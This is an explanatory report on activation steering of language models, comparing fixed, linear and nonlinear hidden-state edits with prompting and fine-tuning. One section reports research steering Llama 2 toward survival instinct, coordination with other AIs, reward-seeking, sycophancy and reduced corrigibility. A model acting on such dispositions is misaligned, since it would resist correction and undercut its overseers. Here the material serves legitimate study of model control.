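# Editing hidden states to control language models: what linear and nonlinear methods can do, and where they fall short of training

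## Hidden states and the ways to change a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers who want it to behave differently, for example to write more formally or refuse fewer harmless requests, usually change the text it receives or train it further. Activation steering, a newer method, changes the intermediate numbers the network computes while it runs, without changing the input text or the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines a related term, representation engineering, which also includes some changes to weights.

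### From tokens to probabilities

The models in this report are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up each token in a table that lists *d* numbers for every token in its vocabulary. That list is the token's first hidden state, also called an activation. One can picture it as a point in a space of *d* dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), *d* is 4,096, and 32 layers revise each token's hidden state one after another.

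Each layer makes its revision in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in full. The first is attention. A layer has several attention heads, and for the token at a given position each head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. The head takes the weighted sum of the hidden states at those positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the current token's state. This is the only point at which information passes between tokens. The second step, the feed-forward network, treats each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one learned matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. In effect, each number in the middle measures how well the hidden state matches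 some learned pattern, and the size of the match sets how much of a learned vector the network adds. In symbols, the state after layer ℓ is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the attention update and mₗ the feed-forward update. Since every layer only adds, the final state is the original token entry plus all the updates from all the layers, a sum that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out term by term. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it.

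After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Only the state at the last position is used to predict the next token, because attention gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole text. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

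A vector added to the stream at one layer stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do clear out old information. Attention also carries the edit forward to later tokens. Modern transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each step reads it, so the step responds to the state's direction and barely to its length. Adding a very large vector therefore makes everything else in the state a smaller share of what the next layer reads. Even a simple edit has complex effects, because every layer above it contains nonlinear functions.

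### Prompts, edits and weights

Prompting changes the model's input by putting an instruction or a few worked examples before the user's text. The added text passes through the same layers as everything else. Prompting requires only the ability to send text to the model, needs little or no data, and can be undone by deleting the added text. However, the model must process the extra tokens on each request, and they use up part of the limited length of text it can take in. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare the main ways of adapting a model in *From Weights to Activations* and note that results can also shift with the wording of the prompt and the order of its examples.

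An activation edit changes hidden states while the model runs. Applying one requires running code between two layers, which the model's provider and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do, but users of an ordinary chat interface cannot. The simplest edits come from comparing hidden states on examples with and without the wanted behaviour, and a small set of examples can be enough. For a model of Gaperon's width, a single vector is 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. According to Wehner and colleagues, applying it adds negligible computation. An operator can turn it on or off, or adjust its strength, for each request.

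Fixed vectors have these advantages, but not all activation edits do. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network as the edit, with 97.6 million trained parameters for a 2-billion-parameter model and 255 million for a 9-billion-parameter model. Its training data covers about 16,000 concepts.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, using training examples to compute how each weight should change to make the desired output more likely. This requires access to the weights, a training set and, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), usually about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model. Each variant is then a complete model. Ostermann and colleagues class full fine-tuning as hard to reverse, which is true in a limited sense. Anyone who kept the old weights can reload them, but a server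 must hold two full copies to switch between old and new behaviour from one request to the next.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), is a form of fine-tuning that freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns only a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has one column and A has one row, they hold only 8,192 between them. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions sharing one copy of the original weights would occupy about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Once an engineer has added BA into W, the model runs exactly as fast as before, and subtracting BA restores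 the original.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, using slightly more than two thirds of the computation per training pass. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than its thin matrices could store. A server can also keep many LoRA corrections in memory at once and apply a different one to each request. LoRA can therefore switch behaviour per request, an ability often cited as the selling point of activation edits.

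### Three classes of edit

Let h be the hidden state at one layer and one token, and h' the state that replaces it. The simplest edit is a fixed addition:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, which sets the direction of the push, and α is the strength, which scales the push. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, write the same formula with labels for layer and position, since an operator may choose a different strength at each. Doubling v and halving α gives the same edit, so strengths from two papers are comparable only if both scale their vectors alike. For example, if the hidden state is h = (3, 4), with v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the edited state is (5, 4).

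A general linear edit is

h' = Ah + b

where A is a square matrix and b a vector. (The letter A is unrelated to the A in LoRA.) Mathematicians would call this map affine and keep "linear" for the case b = 0; "linear edit" here covers both. If A is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and b is αv, the formula reduces to the fixed addition. Another choice of A deletes whatever component h has along v and turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), an operation that researchers use to suppress a concept. For an example between those two, let A halve the first coordinate and keep the second, and let b = (2, 0). Then h' = (0.5 × 3 + 2, 4) = (3.5, 4). This edit moves the first coordinate half the way towards 4, wherever it started.

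A nonlinear edit is any h' = f(h) that no choice of A and b can reproduce. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes one that keeps the length of h but rotates it until its cosine with v, which measures how closely their directions align, reaches a chosen value. For example, if v = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with v. For a target cosine of 0.8, the edit gives (4, 3), also of length 5. In thousands of dimensions, many states have the required length and cosine, so the method uses a sample of reference hidden states to estimate which one disturbs other features least.

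Applying the same three edits to a second state, (−3, 4), brings out how they differ.

| Edit | (3, 4) becomes | Change | (−3, 4) becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (−1, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Linear, halfway to 4 | (3.5, 4) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 4) | (3.5, 0) |
| Nonlinear, cosine of 0.8 | (4, 3) | (1, −1) | (4, 3) | (7, −1) |

A quick test for linearity is that a linear edit always sends the midpoint of two states to the midpoint of their results. The midpoint of the two states above is (0, 4), and the linear edit sends it to (2, 4), midway between (3.5, 4) and (0.5, 4). The angle-setting edit is not linear, because it sends both original states to (4, 3) but their midpoint to (3.2, 2.4).

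Nonlinear edits can be far more complex than this. A baseline in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) trains a nonlinear classifier to recognise behaviours from hidden states, then moves h in the direction that most improves the classifier's score, so the direction varies from state to state. Jin and colleagues learn a velocity for each point in the space, given a description of the wanted concept. They then move h in three short steps, calculating each step from where the last one ended. If the velocity were the same everywhere, their method would reduce to adding a fixed vector.

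### Straight directions and nonlinear edits

Researchers usually justify steering vectors with the linear representation hypothesis. It proposes that networks represent concepts as directions, and that the further a hidden state extends along a concept's direction, the more of that concept is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version covers every feature a network uses, and known counterexamples contradict it. The weak version covers only some features and is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

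A concept can have a straight direction even if the best edit for it is nonlinear, so the hypothesis can hold even when a nonlinear edit beats a linear one. The angle-setting edit above, for example, is nonlinear but uses one straight direction, v. The edit that Vogels and colleagues propose also always pushes along a fixed vector. It is nonlinear because it computes, for each hidden state, the largest strength that keeps the result within the range typical of the wanted behaviour.

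A linear edit can also work on a curved representation. Among the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list are the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Turning every state by one seventh of a circle would move each day to the next, and this edit is linear because turning by a fixed angle is multiplication by a matrix. (Turning each state to a fixed target, as in the worked example, is nonlinear because the angle differs from state to state.) The shape of a concept and the class of edit that controls it best are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

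Even where a straight direction exists for a concept, the direction for reading the concept may differ from the direction for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers. For example, suppose an amount c of some concept adds (c, 0) to the hidden state, and an amount n of an unrelated property adds (n, n). The state is then (c + n, n). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers c exactly, so the reading direction is (1, −1). But raising c by one without changing n requires adding (1, 0). Adding the reading direction instead would raise c by two and, as a side effect, lower n by one. A concept might also be perfectly readable in the hidden states but have no influence on what the model does, a possibility that *Representation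 Without Control* (2026) sets out to test.

A second confusion is about whether linear edits depend on the input. Only the fixed addition treats all inputs alike, though people often speak as if every "linear" edit did. A general linear edit changes h by (A − I)h + b, where I is the identity matrix, and this change varies with h whenever A differs from I. In the table, the linear edit moves one state by 0.5 and the other by 3.5. Jin and colleagues mark fixed vectors as independent of the current hidden state and learned affine edits as dependent on it, yet elsewhere in the same paper they count affine maps among the nonlinear methods. This confusion can lead to misread results, because an input-dependent edit can beat a fixed vector without nonlinearity being needed. To show that it was needed, the nonlinear edit would have to beat a linear one whose matrix A was free to vary.

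Researchers disagree about how far edits to hidden states can control a language model, and about when a prompt or further training would do better. Some hold that adding a fixed direction is often enough, while others hold that prompting and weight training work better. A third group holds that edits can succeed, provided they are nonlinear or depend on the input. The strongest claim is that trained edits can match fine-tuning, which its defenders support partly with derivations that link edits to changes in weights.

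## The case for adding a fixed direction

Steering vectors are easy to make. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built theirs from a single pair of prompts, which takes two ordinary runs of the model and no training. Any machine that can run the model can therefore also produce the edit. An operator can then adjust the edit's strength smoothly, which isn't possible with a word in a prompt. The edit is also easy to remove, but so is a LoRA correction, so the main advantage over fine-tuning is that the edit takes less work to make.

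Turner and colleagues also argue that a vector may draw out behaviour that no prompt can. For example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians would have the parts it needs for eloquent mathematics, but it would assign such text a low probability whatever the prompt, because its training text contained none. Adding one vector for eloquence and another for mathematics might bring out both. This is speculative, and today's chat models write eloquent mathematics when asked. Turner and colleagues concede that prompting and fine-tuning are both more flexible, and they doubt that an edit could teach a model a new skill.

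### The mean-difference method

Most steering vectors come from one recipe. A researcher collects examples that show the wanted behaviour and examples that lack it, keeping the two groups as alike as possible in other ways. The researcher runs the model on each example and records the hidden state at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over the answer. The steering vector is the average for the first group minus the average for the second:

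v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Suppose the hidden state has two dimensions. The positive examples give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the negative examples give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so v = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1). If the examples come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same v. Here the differences are (2, 0) and (4, −2), which average to (3, −1).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of examples share, and chance differences shrink with more examples. Any difference that always accompanies the behaviour remains. If the polite examples are all longer than the rude ones, adding v will push the model towards longer text as well as politeness.

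Adding v at strength 1 moves the negative average (1, 2) to the positive average (4, 1), and strength 0.5 moves it halfway, to (2.5, 1.5). Every other state moves by the same amount, including those that don't need to change. The positive example (5, 1) moves to (8, 0), further out than anything in the data.

The researcher still has to choose a layer and a strength, usually by trial. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1 and looked for the largest effect on 50 test questions. The best layer was the 13th in a model with 7 billion parameters and usually the 14th or 15th in one with 13 billion. They then tried a range of strengths and stayed below those at which the text deteriorated. This search can take far longer than computing the vector, because each candidate strength requires generating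 and scoring new text. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) needed about an hour per task for the search on a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Directions from probes and principal components

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict which of the two groups a hidden state belongs to. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a probe with logistic regression on about 100 pairs of prompts. The probe gives each hidden state h a probability of showing the concept, sigmoid(w·h + b), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They divide the learned weight vector w by its length and use the result as the steering vector.

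On the four states above, logistic regression approaches the direction (1, 0) as training continues, because the widest gap between the groups lies along the first coordinate. The probe ignores the second coordinate, although the groups differ there on average. If a lower second coordinate is part of the behaviour, (1, 0) leaves that part out. If it is an accident of the examples, (3, −1) also changes something irrelevant. We can't tell which is true from the four states alone. This is one way that the direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction for changing it.

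Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of states varies most, without using the labels. For the four states pooled together, that direction is exactly (3, −1), because the behaviour accounts for most of the variation. Panickssery and colleagues note that PCA and mean difference tend to give similar vectors. The two differ when something other than the behaviour varies more. If the positives were (4, 11) and (4, −9) and the negatives (1, 12) and (1, −8), the group averages and v would stay the same, but the principal component would lie almost entirely along the second coordinate. PCA also doesn't determine the direction's sign, so the researcher has to check which way along the line leads to the behaviour.

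### The first results, 2023 to 2024

Turner and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 in the first version of their paper, *Activation Addition*. To make a vector for affection, they subtracted the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". They scaled the difference and added it to the hidden states near the start of the user's text. Given "I hate you because", the edited model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

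A later revision added tests on LLaMA-3, a Meta model from 2024. In one, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The vector raised success from 42% to 67% on negative reviews and from 14% to 27% on positive ones. Toxicity, a classifier's score for offensive language, fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108. Turner and colleagues call the result on negative reviews state of the art, but they compare LLaMA-3 with rival methods run on older models. When the vector and the best rival method were both tested on OPT, an older model, the rival succeeded 62% of the time and the vector 56%, though the rival's text was much less fluent.

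A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs in Contrastive Activation Addition. (Later papers often cite the conference version of the same work, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one of which shows the behaviour. Because only that letter differs, nearly everything else cancels when the hidden states are subtracted. The method averages the differences at the letter and adds the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

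The tests covered seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) and corrigibility (accepting correction by the developers). The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour. For the last two columns, the model received a system prompt (a standing instruction) asking for the behaviour.

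| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No edit | Strength +1 | Prompt only | Prompt and +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Short-term reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
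| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Adding the vector strengthened six of the seven behaviours and slightly weakened the other, sycophancy. For five behaviours, the vector and the prompt together had a stronger effect than either alone. Panickssery and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand and acknowledge that better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

Choosing a letter is an artificial task, so GPT-4 also scored the smaller model's free-form answers out of ten. The vector raised corrigibility from 2.8 to 4.7 and the preference for short-term reward from 1.7 to 4.4, but did not change refusal. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning on the same questions took ten minutes on two GPUs and moved the free-form scores further for five of the seven behaviours. For sycophancy, the fine-tuned model did well on multiple-choice questions but showed no sycophancy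 in free-form answers, where the vector had a small effect.

### Finding directions with a nonlinear predictor

Better directions might extend the method to harder concepts. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, look for them with a nonlinear predictor called a Recursive Feature Machine. At each layer they train the predictor f to recognise a concept from hidden states. They then compute its gradient ∇f at each of the n training examples, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would alter the prediction most. Because f is nonlinear, the gradients differ from one example to the next. They combine them in one matrix:

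M = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

The predictor is most sensitive, on average, along the top eigenvector of M. The method retrains the predictor to give more weight to the sensitive directions, recomputes M, and repeats. Although this search is nonlinear, the edit is a fixed addition of εc at every layer and every token, where c is the final eigenvector and ε is a constant.

With vectors found this way from as few as 64 labelled prompts, Beaglehole and colleagues made Llama and Gemma models with 8 and 9 billion parameters answer English questions in Mandarin, write in verse, and give products any rating from one star to five. They also made Llama take "Newton" to mean Cam Newton, the American football player. Adding one vector per layer made a model that was asked to restate Python programs translate them into JavaScript instead. Of the 15 translations they ran, all given top marks by an AI judge, 14 worked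 and passed at least five tests. They find it surprising that this method works, because telling Chinese from English is trivial and there is no obvious reason why adding the direction that separates them should make a model translate.

The nonlinear search mattered more for some tasks than for others. PCA produced no valid JavaScript, but every method did about equally well on human languages. Hsu and colleagues, who include Beaglehole, later compared directions found by mean difference, logistic regression and the Recursive Feature Machine on 11 tasks and four models. With a fixed strength, mean difference gave the best average on two models and logistic regression on the other two. When they let the strength vary with the input, the Recursive Feature Machine came first on three models and tied with logistic regression on the fourth.

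The journal *Science* published a larger version of the work in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), it covers 512 concepts, including moods, fears and places. Finding and steering towards a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models responded better, though the researchers could not test closed commercial ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports more limited results for Pythia, an older family of small models. Five of 23 groups of concepts counted as steerable at 160 million parameters and nine at 6.9 billion, based on a linear score that closely tracked the effect of steering. The number did not rise over the last doubling in size.

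### Personality traits

Anthropic researchers applied the mean-difference method to personality in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. They instructed a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then its opposite. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. They averaged the hidden states over each answer and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

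In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when such directions form by applying this method to copies of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at many points in its training. They add cμv/‖v‖, where μ is the average length of a hidden state at that layer and ‖v‖ is the length of v. At c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the average hidden state, so strengths are comparable between versions of the model. Vectors for traits such as malice and sycophancy worked after 0.22% of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, which uses general text. These early vectors also steered the finished chat model. A vector for humour hardly worked even at the end of pretraining.

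The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero, so the overlap is real but partial. A vector can evidently steer the model even when its direction differs considerably from the final one. This helps when building a vector from few examples, but it also means that successful steering is weak evidence that the vector matches the exact direction the model uses to represent the trait.

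Persona vectors can also be used during fine-tuning, in a method called preventative steering. Suppose some useful training data also teaches sycophancy. The developer adds the sycophancy vector while the model trains on that data. If fitting the data takes ten units of sycophancy and the vector supplies eight, the weights need to learn only two. The developer removes the vector after training, leaving the model with only the two units it learned.

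Preventative steering gives only partial protection. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative vector, sycophancy ended at 28%, 60% and 76% in the three models, and hallucination at 70%, 77% and 95%. Coherence held steady, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed, but the models' refusals of harmful requests shifted. *VSPO* (2026) uses vectors in reinforcement learning to vary the answers the model learns from. Both methods use the vector as a training tool, and the lasting change is in the weights.

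### One direction, varying strength

In the worked example, a fixed addition pushed states that needed no push. One remedy keeps the direction but computes the strength from each state. Zhang and colleagues choose the probability they want their probe to give, and the probe's formula is simple enough to solve for the smallest push that reaches it. States that already meet the target receive no push, which makes the edit nonlinear. On the most toxic prompts in their test, this cut the toxicity of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.18 to 0.09, while Activation Addition cut it only to 0.16.

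Hsu and colleagues instead learn how the strength should vary:

h' = h + (c·h + c₀)d

The steering vector d stays fixed, while the vector c and the number c₀, which set the strength, are trained on ten prompts with the desired completions. Multiplying out the formula gives h' = (I + dcᵀ)h + c₀d, which has the form Ah + b, so this is a linear edit that depends on the input. The "halfway to 4" edit in the previous section is an example, with d = (1, 0), c = (−0.5, 0) and c₀ = 2.

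Across the 11 tasks, two of which concern refusals, the learned strength raised average accuracy from 65% to 87% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 88% on Llama-3.1-70B. The gain was small for positive sentiment, from 86% to 87.5%, and the fixed strength did better on pompous vocabulary. The gains were much larger on step-by-step arithmetic, from 42% to 76%, and on translation, from 43% to 65%. A fixed vector therefore seems to be enough for tone and style, where every sentence needs much the same push, but not for tasks where the right push changes from word to word. In one demonstration, the learned strength made one field of a structured answer positive and another negative, which no constant strength could do.

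The method also beat LoRA on three of the four models, by 0.6 to 10.5 points over ten tasks. Hsu and colleagues gave both methods the same ten completions, but their own method also used up to 200 labelled prompts to find the direction. The comparison therefore covers only cases where completions are scarce and labelled prompts are easy to get.

A control experiment complicates the claim that the direction carries the concept. On Qwen2.5-7B, random directions scored 32% with a fixed strength, as expected if the direction matters. With a learned strength they scored 72%, higher than the proper direction with a fixed strength, so much of the improvement must come from training the strength. Proper directions with a learned strength still did better, at 87%. An operator can also use the same vector to detect a behaviour and to change it. Proper directions detected their concepts with 93% to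 97% accuracy on average across layers, compared with 70% to 74% for directions taken from LoRA.

### Local linearity and control theory

Because the layers above an edit are nonlinear, its final effect is hard to predict. Up close, however, a smooth curve looks straight. If φ is the function that a layer computes and δ a small change to its input, then

φ(h + δ) ≈ φ(h) + Jδ

where the matrix J, the Jacobian, lists how much each output number moves for a small change in each input number. This holds near any single state. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, make a stronger claim: within a layer, J stays similar from one prompt to another. An engineer could then compute it once per layer and use it to plan edits for any prompt. The claim concerns how a model responds to small changes, so it is separate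 from the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns how a model stores concepts.

A small example shows why the Jacobian helps. Suppose a layer doubles any push along some feature, and the feature should end up 4 units higher after that layer. A push of 2 before the layer would do it, and so would a push of 4 after it. If large pushes do disproportionate harm, so that the cost is the sum of their squares, the best plan is 1.6 before and 0.8 after. The total effect is 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, at a cost of 3.2 instead of 4 or 16. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering since 1960, solves such problems over many steps and dimensions, weighing missed targets against the size of the pushes. Skifstad and colleagues treat each layer as one step and add

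u = (β − v·h)Kv

to the last token's hidden state. Here v is the layer's mean-difference vector scaled to length one, v·h measures how much of the feature is present, and β is the target amount. The regulator computes the matrix K from the Jacobians. Each layer therefore has a fixed direction, Kv, and a strength that shrinks to zero as the state reaches its target. This has the same form as the edit of Hsu and colleagues, with calculation in place of training.

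The evidence for local linearity is strongest at the two ends of the network. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored the alignment of their dominant directions from 0 to 1. Scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers, where most steering takes place, they were around 0.5 even for prompts on a single topic. They also derive a limit on the error of the linear plan, which includes a term that grows with the square of the distance from a typical state. The limit held in ten test runs on the same model, but its constants were estimated from sampled runs, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a new prompt or a much larger push.

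The edits reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.2% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.1% to 0.1% on Llama-3-8B, while the best of the earlier methods left about 0.5% on each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a combined score for true and informative answers rose from 55 to 85 on Qwen2.5-32B, but MMLU accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. The tests covered eight models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with only limited runs on the two largest.

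Local linearity explains only part of the improvement. Skifstad and colleagues also built a simpler controller that steers towards the same targets without using Jacobians. It scored 79 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-32B, so most of the gain on that model came from setting a target and correcting towards it. The Jacobians made more difference on Gemma-2-2B, where the controller that used them scored 68, the simpler controller 58 and the unedited model 49.

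## The case for prompting and weight training

Most of the results so far compare edited models with unedited ones, or one kind of edit with another. Sceptics of steering point out that an operator can also fine-tune the model or, most simply, prompt it. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a few sentences of plain English can often achieve the same effect as a vector with less damage to the text. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, fine-tuning usually moved free-form scores further than vectors did.

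### How AxBench works

The sceptics' main evidence is a benchmark called *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It compares twelve methods for making a model work a given concept into its answer while still answering the question. The tests cover two layers in each of two Google chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters), with a separate list of 500 concepts for each layer. Typical concepts are references to rental services, biographical information about a person, and the syntax of C++ programs.

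For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses to different questions. The methods that need training data learned from these examples, which cost less than a cent per concept. For the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept, which went before the user's question. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) later repeated this procedure with prompts averaging 93 tokens and reported a score of 1.079 on the larger model, close to the original 1.075.

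The test used ten general questions per concept, with responses of up to 128 tokens. For each steering method, five questions were used to choose the best of 14 strengths for the concept, and the other five were used for scoring. Prompts were not tuned this way, so the procedure did not favour them.

GPT-4o-mini then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept (c), whether it related to the user's instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

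overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

In one example, the user asked for an explanation of natural selection, and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared nature to an artist patiently chiselling a sculpture. It was rated 1 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of these ratings is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

A trained vector at low strength produced an explanation without the concept, which was rated 0 for the concept and 2 and 1 on the other two measures. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1, but the overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero. The harmonic mean divides by each rating, so its value here is the limit as the concept rating approaches zero, and that limit is zero however good the other two ratings are. With those two unchanged, a concept rating of 0.1 would give 0.26, and 0.01 would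 give 0.03. Another vector, applied too strongly, turned the answer into gibberish about friends and good times, which was rated 1, 0 and 0 and so also scored zero overall.

The judge's ratings have limits. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that they had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings of five people, whose own ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate. The instruction rating covers only whether the response is on topic, so a fluent, relevant answer full of false statements could get full marks.

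### What AxBench found

The table gives average overall scores at layer 20, which Wu and colleagues tested in both models.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Hidden states, by a trained linear edit | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | Some weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
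| ReFT-r1 | Hidden states, by a trained vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | Hidden states, by a computed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Hidden states, by a feature's vector | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored highest on both models, with a much larger lead on the 9-billion-parameter one. Mean difference, the standard way to compute steering vectors, did badly. It scored 0.178, about what a method would get if 12% of its responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

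Weight training also scored below prompting. LoRA got little more than half of prompting's score on the larger model, so the AxBench results don't support the claim that training beats every other method. On the smaller model, full fine-tuning scored 0.714 and prompting 0.731, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to test full fine-tuning on only 20 of the 500 concepts, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

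Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is far behind both prompting and fine-tuning. Their conclusion about fine-tuning depends on classifying LoReFT as a fine-tuning method. LoReFT learns small matrices from training examples, but it applies them to hidden states and doesn't change the model's weights, so it is an activation edit. With LoReFT included among the edits, the best edit beat LoRA on both models. On the larger model, even ReFT-r1, a single trained vector, did slightly better than LoRA.

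The training data may partly explain the poor result for mean difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, and Gemma wrote those without it, in answer to different questions. The vector therefore probably contains the difference between the two models' writing styles as well as the concept.

In this large-scale test, the same vectors were good at recognising concepts but poor at changing them. Given one text with the concept and one without, the mean-difference direction at layer 20 of the smaller model ranked them correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for asking a language model directly. Probes matched mean difference at recognition but were even worse at steering, with a steering score of 0.091.

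### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Another language model usually labels each feature with the concept that the texts matching it most strongly seem to share. To steer with a feature, an operator adds it to the hidden state or sets the amount of it in the state to a fixed value.

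Features looked promising because one training run yields thousands of candidate vectors without any labelled examples. AxBench took its concepts from feature labels, which should have raised their scores. The low scores could mean that the features are poor tools for steering, or that their labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss abstract ideas. They also tried choosing the features that best recognised each concept in the training data, but this lowered the average steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

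Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the problem was largely the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most reliably. They kept the best matches, up to 50 per site, and chose a steering strength for each. On Gemma-2-9B, the features matched to tags from several sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

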